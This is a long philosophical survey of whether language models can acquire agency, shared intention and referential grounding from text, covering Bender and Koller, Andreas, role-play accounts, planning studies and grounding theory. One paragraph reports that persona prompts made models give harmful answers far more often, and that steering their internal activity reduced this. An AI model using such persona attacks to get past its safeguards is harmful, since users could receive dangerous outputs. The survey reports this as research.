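# Whether Agency and Joint Intention Can Be Learned from Text Alone

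## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs trained on a very large amount of human writing to predict text. Much of that writing comes from people who were pursuing goals and doing things together, for example making requests and promises, planning trips, or dividing up work. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a system can acquire agency (the capacity to pursue goals) and joint intention (the intention to do something together with someone else) from such writing. The dispute is partly about language models and partly about older questions of what agency is and whether language depends on it.

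A programmer and a language model are working on a program whose parser, the part that reads files, is faulty and has no tests. The model writes, "I'll do the tests while you fix the parser." A colleague who wrote this would be making a commitment, so the programmer could leave the tests alone, plan the afternoon around them, and complain if they weren't done. The model may only have produced a likely sentence, one that programmers tend to say at that point in a conversation.

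The sentence is a commitment only if the system acts on it afterward. The system has to start on the tests, or look for a way to start, and leave the parser to the programmer, who has taken it on. If the first tests fail to run, it has to detect this and try something else, and if it can't do the tests at all, it has to tell the programmer. A sentence can be a likely continuation of the text without any of this being true. It is harder to say whether meeting all these conditions would be enough, and some theorists would also require a living body with something to lose.

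### Agency, intention, joint intention, reference

Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions, checking their results and adjusting. This is close to the view of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who describes agents in *The Evolution of Agency* as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them, and monitor how well the behaviour works. Philosophers often require more. On the standard conception, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, to act is to do something intentionally, though the entry grants that beings incapable of intentional action seem to be agents too. Other definitions require much less. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as agents because a persistent internal state and biological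 objectives organise their behaviour. Agency therefore doesn't prove intelligence, and an intelligent system might lack agency.

An intention is a settled plan to do something, which guides later reasoning and tends not to be reconsidered without reason. It differs from a wish, since people can intend to exercise without wanting to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's phrase for intention, "choice with commitment". In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains this commitment through the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since he has not yet worked out how to get from the airport to her house, and he needs to do so in time. It rules out other options, such as buying a ticket to Paris, and without new information he has reason not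 to reconsider it. A plan need not include its foreseen side effects. Someone who intends to run the tests may know that this will slow the computer down without intending to slow it down.

A joint intention is the intention of two or more agents to do something together, as opposed to parallel intentions that happen to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's case of people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends only to reach the shelter. If the same people made the same movements as dancers performing a piece, they would be doing something together, although an onlooker might see no difference. Philosophers disagree about what the dancers have that the people running from the rain lack. One well-known answer is a joint commitment, which no party can cancel alone and which entitles each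 to object if another breaks it.

Referential grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. When the programmer says "the parser", the words are about one particular piece of code. A learner with only a dictionary could follow words to other words but never reach the code. Grounding and agency can each occur without the other. For example, a road sign refers to a town without pursuing a goal, and a flytrap has goals, on the low bar, without having words. We therefore can't determine whether a model can commit itself to anything just by determining whether its words refer.

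### From predicting text to acting

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 took in as "met", "aph" and "ysics". At each point in a text the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The training procedure then scores it with a loss:

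loss = −ln P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a text in the training data contains "I'll do the tests while you fix the parser", and the model is predicting "parser", counted here as one token for simplicity. If the model gives "parser" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The loss depends only on these predictions, so whether the writer ever did the tests does not affect it unless the text later mentions that, which only adds more tokens to predict.

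The product is a pre-trained model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given the sentence about the tests, the model might well write the programmer's reply next, because a reply is a plausible continuation.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful and honest ones. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Some of this training uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

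A language-model agent is a model of this kind running in a loop with memory and tools. A surrounding program carries out any instructions in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back as new input. An agent that writes "I'll do the tests" can therefore go on to run them.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this order of construction with the biological one. Brains are for controlling a body, and prediction is a by-product of control, whereas developers optimise a language model for prediction first and add control afterwards. The concern is a bottleneck between the part that predicts and the part that acts. Inferring from this order that the finished system only predicts would be what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks later training, which optimises for other things, and mistakes the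 objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

### Two kinds of text

Recorded text is text that others wrote earlier, and the model learns from it without affecting it. In pre-training, for example, if the model puts most of its probability on "compiler" where the writer put "parser", the next input still has "parser" in it. Interactive text is text exchanged with a person, program or other model that responds to what the system writes. An agent that types a wrong command gets an error message that would not have existed otherwise.

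Interactive text and recorded text are both strings of tokens, and nobody could tell them apart by looking. A debugging session is interactive text for whoever types the commands, because they see the results of their own actions. The log of that session is recorded text for any model that later trains on it, since the model only reads about those results.

A model in conversation can meet the consequences of its words without learning from them in any lasting way. It receives replies that its words brought about and can adjust for the rest of the conversation, but its weights do not change unless developers train it on the outcome. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) distinguishes between language competence, language use and linguistic agency. Competence is the capacity to recognise or generate linguistic forms, and use puts those forms to work in a task or exchange. The paper reserves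 "linguistic agency" for cases where the consequences of what an agent says go on to form that agent. By this standard, a pre-trained model would have competence at most, and a chatbot whose weights never change would also have use but little linguistic agency.

"Text alone" can mean strictly that a system has learned only from recorded text, or loosely that everything the system takes in and gives out is text, including the answers it gets from people and programs. A critic who says that nothing trained on text alone could be an agent may therefore not be contradicting an engineer who points to a system that repairs software by typing commands.

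### The sceptical argument

Sceptics differ in their theories, but the core of their case goes like this:

1. Using language is a way of acting with others.
2. Acting with others needs agents with goals and commitments.
3. Recorded text preserves the products of this activity, not the activity.
4. So learning from recorded text yields neither agency nor joint intention.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, come close to holding this view in full. They are enactivists, who think mind and meaning arise from what a living body does to keep itself going. They see a language as a practice that people take part in, so there is no complete thing called English for a dataset to capture. In their view, training data "freeze" a snapshot of that practice. Birhane and McGann compare language to a river, because water carried off in buckets is no longer the river, however much someone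 takes. On goals and commitments, they hold that a language model has nothing at stake in what it produces and functions as a tool in any activity.

Research on how agency evolved also supports the second premise. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) describes a series of increasingly complex kinds of agent on the line that led to humans, who then formed shared agencies and coordinated them through language. This describes the order of events in one lineage, and the claim that a machine has to follow the same order needs its own argument.

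A sceptic need not think poorly of what the models can do. *Transforming Agency* (2024) denies that they are agents, but also warns against calling them "stochastic parrots".

Step 4 follows from step 3 only if a learner cannot pick up an activity from its products, and sometimes a learner plainly can. The transcript of a chess game is a product of play, and Millière and Buckner do not find it very mysterious that a model trained on thousands of transcripts produces plausible moves. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the list of moves is a complete record of a chess game, so hardly anything is lost in writing it down. If Birhane and McGann are right, a written record of a conversation loses much more, because tone, shared circumstances and people's reasons for speaking leave few traces or none. Whether step 4 follows therefore depends largely on how much information about agents the text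 preserves.

Opponents reject different parts of the argument. Some reject the first premise, or at least deny that it is relevant. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, hold that a word gets its meaning from its place in a web of concepts, and that text provides rich evidence about that web. Someone who agrees can accept that people use language to act together but deny that a learner has to take part in those activities to learn what the words mean.

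The second premise contains two claims, one about goals and one about commitments. Bratman would keep the first and qualify the second. He thinks members of a string quartet can play together, guided by compatible plans, even if they insist that they owe one another nothing. The claim about goals is easy to satisfy under the philosopher Patrick Butlin's definition, by which a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps.

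Those who reject the third premise say that the products contain evidence of the activity that produced them, so predicting them well requires modeling the people who made them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in the opposite direction. They say that anyone can observe models answering questions, and that answering is an act that presupposes beliefs and intentions, so models have beliefs and intentions. They could accept the first two premises and use them as reasons to think the conclusion false.

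Another group does not dispute the argument but says that it concerns the wrong systems, because post-training, tools and conversation might supply what recorded text does not. Millière and Buckner think that many language-model agents arguably meet Butlin's standard, especially those that developers have trained on human preferences or equipped with memory. A sceptic who disagrees needs a premise that rules out interactive text as well as recorded text. Birhane and McGann's claim that nothing is at stake for the model is one such premise. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* more tentatively suggests another, that agency in an engineered system may require learning through interaction with the physical world. The paper counts a simulation as fixed data, like a corpus, and adds that even physical interaction might not give a system objectives of its own.

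### Representing an intention and having one

A crime novelist can track a murderer's intentions throughout a novel without intending to kill anyone. Similarly, a model might represent intentions, and predict text better as a result, without having any of its own.

Researchers can test whether a model represents an intention. On Millière and Buckner's account, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Researchers check for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature off the model's internal activity. They check for use by altering that activity and seeing whether the output changes to match. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and explaining how requires a theory of what the state is for. Suppose a probe could tell, halfway through a transcript, that one of the speakers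 plans to do the tests, and that erasing this information changed how the model continued the transcript. That would be good evidence that the model represents the speaker's intention, but no evidence that the model has one itself, since the speaker could be anybody.

To have the intention, the system would need a state that guides its own actions as a plan does. This state would lead the system to look for ways to carry out the plan, keep it from doing things that conflict with the plan, and last until the job is done or there is a reason to abandon it.

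In a language-model agent, these two can coincide. One of the speakers whose words the model predicts is the system itself, and the surrounding program acts on those words. A state that represents the assistant as intending to do the tests therefore helps produce the next command, and through it the tests. If that state also kept the system from working on the parser and survived a few interruptions, it would not obviously lack anything that a planning view of intention like Bratman's requires. An enactivist would say that the system has nothing at stake. Millière and Buckner also report a more practical worry, from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, that a model's outputs vary too much from one prompt to another for it to have stable beliefs. The same worry applies to plans, since a plan that disappears when someone rephrases the request was never settled.

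### Which systems the argument covers

Read strictly, the argument applies to pre-trained models that have learned only from text. None of the leading systems of late 2026 fits that description, because they also learn from images and go through reinforcement learning. GPT-4V, which Millière and Buckner described in 2024, already accepted images.

With images added, the training data is no longer only text, but it is still recorded. A photograph, like a page, stays the same whatever a model predicts about it, so a sceptic can restate the third premise for pictures with hardly a change. Reinforcement learning is a more serious departure from that premise, because the reward depends on what the model itself produced.

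The strict question still matters for these systems because they begin as pre-trained models, and nobody has settled how much of their later behaviour comes from pre-training. If post-training mostly brings out dispositions already supplied by the recorded data, then what a model can learn from records determines much about the finished agent. If post-training instead builds new capacities, the four steps are irrelevant to any post-trained system, and the sceptic has to rely on claims about bodies, stakes or partners.

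## What a model can learn about agents from text

People write for reasons they seldom state. How much pre-training can contribute to an agent therefore depends on whether a model can infer writers' beliefs and goals from their words. The best-known argument that it can't is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people are trying to do by speaking, such as getting someone to open a window. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression is getting from e to i. Training text contains only form, their term for observable marks or sounds. A model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller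 conclude that it can't learn the relation.

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O is good at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and can't see the islands. After listening for a long time, it can accurately predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

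This may work for a while, because A and B mostly chat about their days and O only has to produce replies that fit. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks B for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to. It can only look for earlier messages with similar wording and send the reply B often gave to them, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept the answer, but all of its meaning comes from A. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O would have to connect the words to real sticks and think of a useful way to use them, and it fails.

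Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" An assistant of 2026 would give sensible advice. Their claim is limited to systems that learn only by predicting text, and an assistant has also been through post-training, so this doesn't refute them. But it makes the bear example weaker evidence, because O fails partly because the two castaways it learned from had never discussed fighting bears, while the web contains plenty about it.

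Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep having new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This overlooks a learner that generalises, for example by picking up how people with a certain aim tend to write. They come close to allowing for this when they discuss a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary writing contains something similar, because novels and memoirs often report what people said alongside what they were trying to achieve. Bender and Koller could answer that a description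 of an intent is only more form.

The octopus doesn't know what coconuts are, which is a problem of reference. It also doesn't know what A is trying to do, and a learner might make progress on this second problem without solving the first.

### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, accepts that training text contains no direct evidence of its authors' mental states. He thinks that a model can infer something about them anyway. In his account, a person with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which leads to an utterance U:

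(B, D) → I → U

The model is given only the text, U. But U depends on the author's beliefs and desires, so estimating them helps predict what the author will write next. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate estimates of this kind, and that these estimates control the model's output much as an author's state of mind controls what the author writes.

Suppose that a model is predicting messages in a software project. Of these messages, 80% come from people who want to release the program today, and 20% from people who want to delay it. One message contains the words "the parser is", and the next word will be either "ready" or "broken". People who want a release write "broken" here 10% of the time, and people who want a delay write it 60% of the time. If the model knows nothing else, the probability of "broken" is:

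0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

Now suppose that the message began "Before anyone merges this". Only 1% of messages from people who want a release begin this way, compared with 12% from people who want a delay. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this author wants a delay is:

(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.024 / 0.032 = 0.75

The probability of "broken" is then:

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.475

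The four opening words raise the probability that the author wants a delay from 20% to 75%, and more than double the probability of "broken". Inferring what the author wants lowers the average loss on the next word from about 0.88 to about 0.69 across messages with this opening, so training favours a model that does so.

A model could do equally well here by storing the fact that this opening often goes with "broken", without estimating anything about the author. But for a thousand openings and a thousand words, it would have to store a million such facts. A model that estimates which of the two kinds of author is writing needs only about four thousand numbers, for how often each kind uses each opening and each word.

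Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Its articles are lists of simple statements, for example that cats are mammals. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them. The training data did not indicate that there were different authors.

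The network's own articles mostly kept to one point of view. Of all the articles it wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A probe reading the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

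These results counter the claim that authors' beliefs leave no usable trace in form. They don't show that the network knew what a cat is. It learned which statements go together, and Andreas could say what the grouping stood for because he knew about the three types. He doesn't regard the network as an agent, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

The same pattern appears with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another experiment, Belinda Li and colleagues worked with models that had processed laboratory instructions. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker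 to indicate that it was empty, the model never suggested pouring it out. Andreas treats this as evidence about beliefs, but in such texts the agent's beliefs about the beaker rarely differ from its actual state, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model represents.

His evidence on goals is weaker. It comes from a test of questions that people on the internet often get wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. Naming an author's goal clearly affected the answers, but the researchers changed only the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what inside the model represented the goal.

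Probe results also need careful interpretation. Millière and Buckner discuss work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth.

### Many characters and no player

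A network that can write as any of three authors doesn't have the beliefs of any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. They distinguish the characters a chatbot produces from the simulator that produces them, which is the pre-trained model plus the procedure that samples words from it. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but in their view the simulator has none, and no agency either, "not even in a degraded sense". They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because at any point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

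Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot only says that it has picked one, then gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues infer that it never had an object in mind. Its answers look just like those of a player who has picked an object, but the model hasn't settled on one, which an intention would require.

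Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix by having the system write the object down in a monologue that the player doesn't see. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can record the object there, provided that the note stays in its input for the rest of the game.

The role-play account describes pre-trained models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the account applies after fine-tuning, which might begin to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. If developers train a model until it nearly always plays the same helpful assistant, it is less obvious that the assistant is only a role.

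### How firmly post-training fixes one character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent the assistant internally. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its internal activity across each role's answers. They also had each model answer as itself. In all three models, the roles differed most along a single direction, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' default character was almost at the consultant end.

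This direction affects behaviour. Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model, when it was told to act as a debugger and asked its name. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end of the direction, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

Much of the assistant seems to come from recorded text. Lu and colleagues took the direction associated with the assistant in post-trained models and applied it to pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama. Those models became more likely to continue "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. They think post-training mostly builds on helpful human characters the model has already learned, and adds other features, such as being an AI.

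The researchers also tested whether the character lasts. Other models, playing users, held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was code or writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted fairly well where the model's next answer would lie on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but not how far it would move from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). A model's character is therefore easier to change than a person's usually is, since the researchers conclude that its position depends mostly on what the user has just said and less on where the model was before.

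Deliberate attacks were more effective. When prompts assigned a model a harmful character, it gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without the character. Preventing the model's activity from falling below a typical level on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering its scores on ability tests. Lu and colleagues say ordinary post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant.

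So post-training changes Shanahan and colleagues' account by giving the model a default character, but in these three models it doesn't remove the other characters. All three are older and weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, whose developers may have made the default character more stable.

### Plans inside models

A model could keep the same character for a whole conversation without having any plans. Most research on plans inside models studies them on a very small scale and tests whether a model has chosen a word before reaching its place in the text.

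Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for the word. Predicting the later word from the model's activity with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes the same word without planning.

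In one test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, sentence openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" makes sense only if "accountant" is already influencing the model. Only the largest model reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, they found internal features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures.

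Researchers can use rhyme to test for longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3 by replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that even the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention. But the models didn't prepare for the new rhyme in the words before it. When pushed toward that rhyme, they were about as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the altered wording.

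Other studies are somewhat more positive. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires both forward and backward planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could often predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, but among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, only the largest in each family showed a clear signal.

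Rhyme may be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched for comparable planning sites for code and cooking and found none its method could use. The paper suggests this is because rhymes have clear features of their own inside the model, whereas types of code and kinds of food don't. The models might still plan for code and cooking in a way the method misses.

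"Accountant" works like a small plan that rules out "a" and guides the next step, but the plan is complete within two words. Goals that last through a whole task are harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal could affect many of a model's answers without any single word revealing it. Researchers would have to trace it back from broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and little work has done this.

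Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning is so weak. In pre-training, a model's wrong guesses never enter its input, so a model that predicts "a" instead of "an" doesn't have to continue from its mistake. Models that must continue from their mistakes, as in some reinforcement learning, may be under more pressure to plan. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis. Their main experiments also used models that had been through post-training, so they can't show which abilities came from recorded text and which came from later training.

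### Cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors think it is a mistake to look for an agent in a language model. They regard these models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already thought and discovered. A library contains the plans of thousands of authors but doesn't pursue any of them. This view is compatible with everything Andreas found, since a good enough index to human writing would presumably sort it by author.

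Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, defend a version of this view, in which a model's words have meaning because the model inherits them from people. They also raise perhaps the best objection to it. Models seem able to invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just made out of text characters. The model can't have inherited what such a name refers to, because nobody has used it that way before, and naming something seems to require an intention. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model can have intentions if attributing them is the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Their response preserves the claim that models are cultural technologies, but it requires accepting that a cultural technology might have intentions.

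The comparison with a library also suits a pre-trained model better than a language-model agent, which can work out what a programmer wants and run the tests. Defenders of Gopnik's view could reply that the goal is still the programmer's. Millière and Buckner cite a similar point from Patrick Butlin, that something can be an agent without desires, and that most language-model agents get their goals from designers instead of developing a coherent set of their own. That seems right, but an employee who runs the tests because a manager asked is still acting.

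### From modelling an agent to being one

Learning to model agents does not make a model an agent. But a crime novelist who tracks a murderer's intentions has other goals, such as finishing the book. Because of those goals, the murderer's intentions determine what happens in the manuscript but don't influence how the novelist acts outside it.

If Shanahan and colleagues are right that the simulator has no goals, a pre-trained model has nothing to limit its characters in this way. Whatever goal it infers for a character directly shapes the next word. A sceptic can take this as proof that nobody is there to have the goal, but it also makes the novelist a poor comparison, since a novelist doesn't act only on the murderer's intentions and would be dangerous if they did. Shanahan and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that once a system can send email or move money, the distinction between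 playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot".

Agency involves checking results and adjusting to them, as well as control over the output. A pre-trained model can continue a story about a burglar by having him try the back door after finding the front door locked. The model itself isn't adjusting to a failure, because it also wrote that the door was locked, and nothing it wrote could fail. If the same model runs in a loop with a command line, it can infer the goal of finishing the tests and issue a command that actually fails. The error message then changes what the model writes next. On the modest definition of agency, this system is pursuing a goal, as long as the goal persists after the error message and whatever the programmer says afterwards. Lu and colleagues found that their models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about code. This is some reason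 for optimism, but they didn't measure whether the models kept to a task.

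## What contact with the world adds to words

Working out what a writer wants doesn't give a model's own words anything to refer to. The octopus had the same problem with coconuts. This problem of reference is older than language models, and its best-known version involves a dictionary.

### The learner with one dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters the learner looks up is defined by more characters, so the learner could memorise the whole dictionary and still not know that one of the strings means "horse".

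Harnad's solution relies on the senses, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains. Seeing a horse produces an iconic representation, an analogue of the shape the horse projects onto the retina. The mind reduces such representations to a categorical one, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things. A name attached to a categorical representation is an elementary symbol, and a learner with enough of these can acquire other words by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description.

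A learner therefore doesn't have to encounter everything. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, assumes that people already know some words and asks how many they need before definitions can supply the rest. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big", and "giant" as "big person". A learner who knows "not", "person" and "big" can work out the other two words, but one who knows only "not" and "person" will go back and forth between "big" and "small" without learning either. Every circle of definitions has to contain at least one word that the learner knows from somewhere else, and a model trained only on text doesn't seem to have any such words.

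### Five relations called grounding

A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that replacing symbols with vectors removes Harnad's problem, since the numbers come from patterns among words. They call the new version the vector grounding problem. It is easy to misunderstand because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations:

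- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, for example "football" to the experience of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, for example "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure that they understand each other, which gives them common ground.
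- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of information, such as a medical database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the vector grounding problem, because each of the other kinds connects representations to more representations. A mental image of a horse is itself a representation, so we still have to explain what makes it an image of a horse. The same is true of a database entry about horses or two people's shared understanding of the word. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

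If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, Harnad's appeal to the senses is incomplete. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on recordings from millions of people learns to predict the next few seconds. It would associate "football" with sights, sounds and movements, but it would only be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model does with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

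### How training could supply reference

The arrangement of a model's vectors may mirror the arrangement of things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which researchers used language models' representations of city names to predict the cities' coordinates with better than chance accuracy. In a 2022 study, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it then produced good codes for other colour terms. Relations of this kind are central to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which proposes that if models refer at all, it is because people's practice of referring has left traces in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

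A matching structure isn't enough to establish reference, however, because such matches are too easy to find. If any pairing is allowed, someone could map the vectors for twenty cities onto twenty colours or twenty chairs. A theory of reference has to explain why the vectors are about the cities rather than the colours or chairs.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but selection didn't give it that function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions, because they respond to edges and evolution kept them for doing so. If one of them responds when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

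Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. People's writing depends on what they see and do, so a model trained on that writing has states that carry information about the same things. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people can think and talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near any, because they learned the word from others.

The comparison between a text-only model and a person who has only read about uranium is weaker than it looks, because the person already knows from experience what metal is and what heavy and hot things feel like. The model has only testimony. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they still think a long, indirect chain can carry the necessary information. If so, this dependence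 affects how much a model knows about uranium more than whether its states can be about uranium.

The second condition is harder to satisfy. Next-token prediction gives a model's states the function of tracking words, but in most domains it doesn't obviously give them the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is post-training. People rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, so training strengthens the states that help the model produce true answers. Suppose that raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Training preserves a state that contributes to the right answer because the state carries information about Australia. If that state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed at its function. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may be enough in formal domains such as board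 games. A model trained only to predict legal moves can develop states that track the position on the board, since this helps it predict the next move.

A critic could object that raters reward what they believe. A false answer that convinces every rater is rewarded as much as a true one, so perhaps the state's function is only to track raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can have the function of representing something even if it is often wrong, as when a nervous animal keeps "detecting" predators that aren't there. But this doesn't show whether rating gives the state the function of tracking the facts or only raters' opinions. Training on code avoids much of this difficulty because a program passes or fails its tests depending on what happens when it runs, whatever a rater thinks of it.

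On this account, cameras and bodies don't automatically help a model refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for reference because its training required only matching. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps and a robot carried them out, but nobody trained the model further on whether the steps worked, so its states gained no new functions. RT-2 did learn to turn images and instructions into robot actions that achieved a goal, which plausibly gave some of its states the function of tracking physical objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same is true of newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

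### Referring to someone you know nothing about

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with the words. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended this view in the 1970s.

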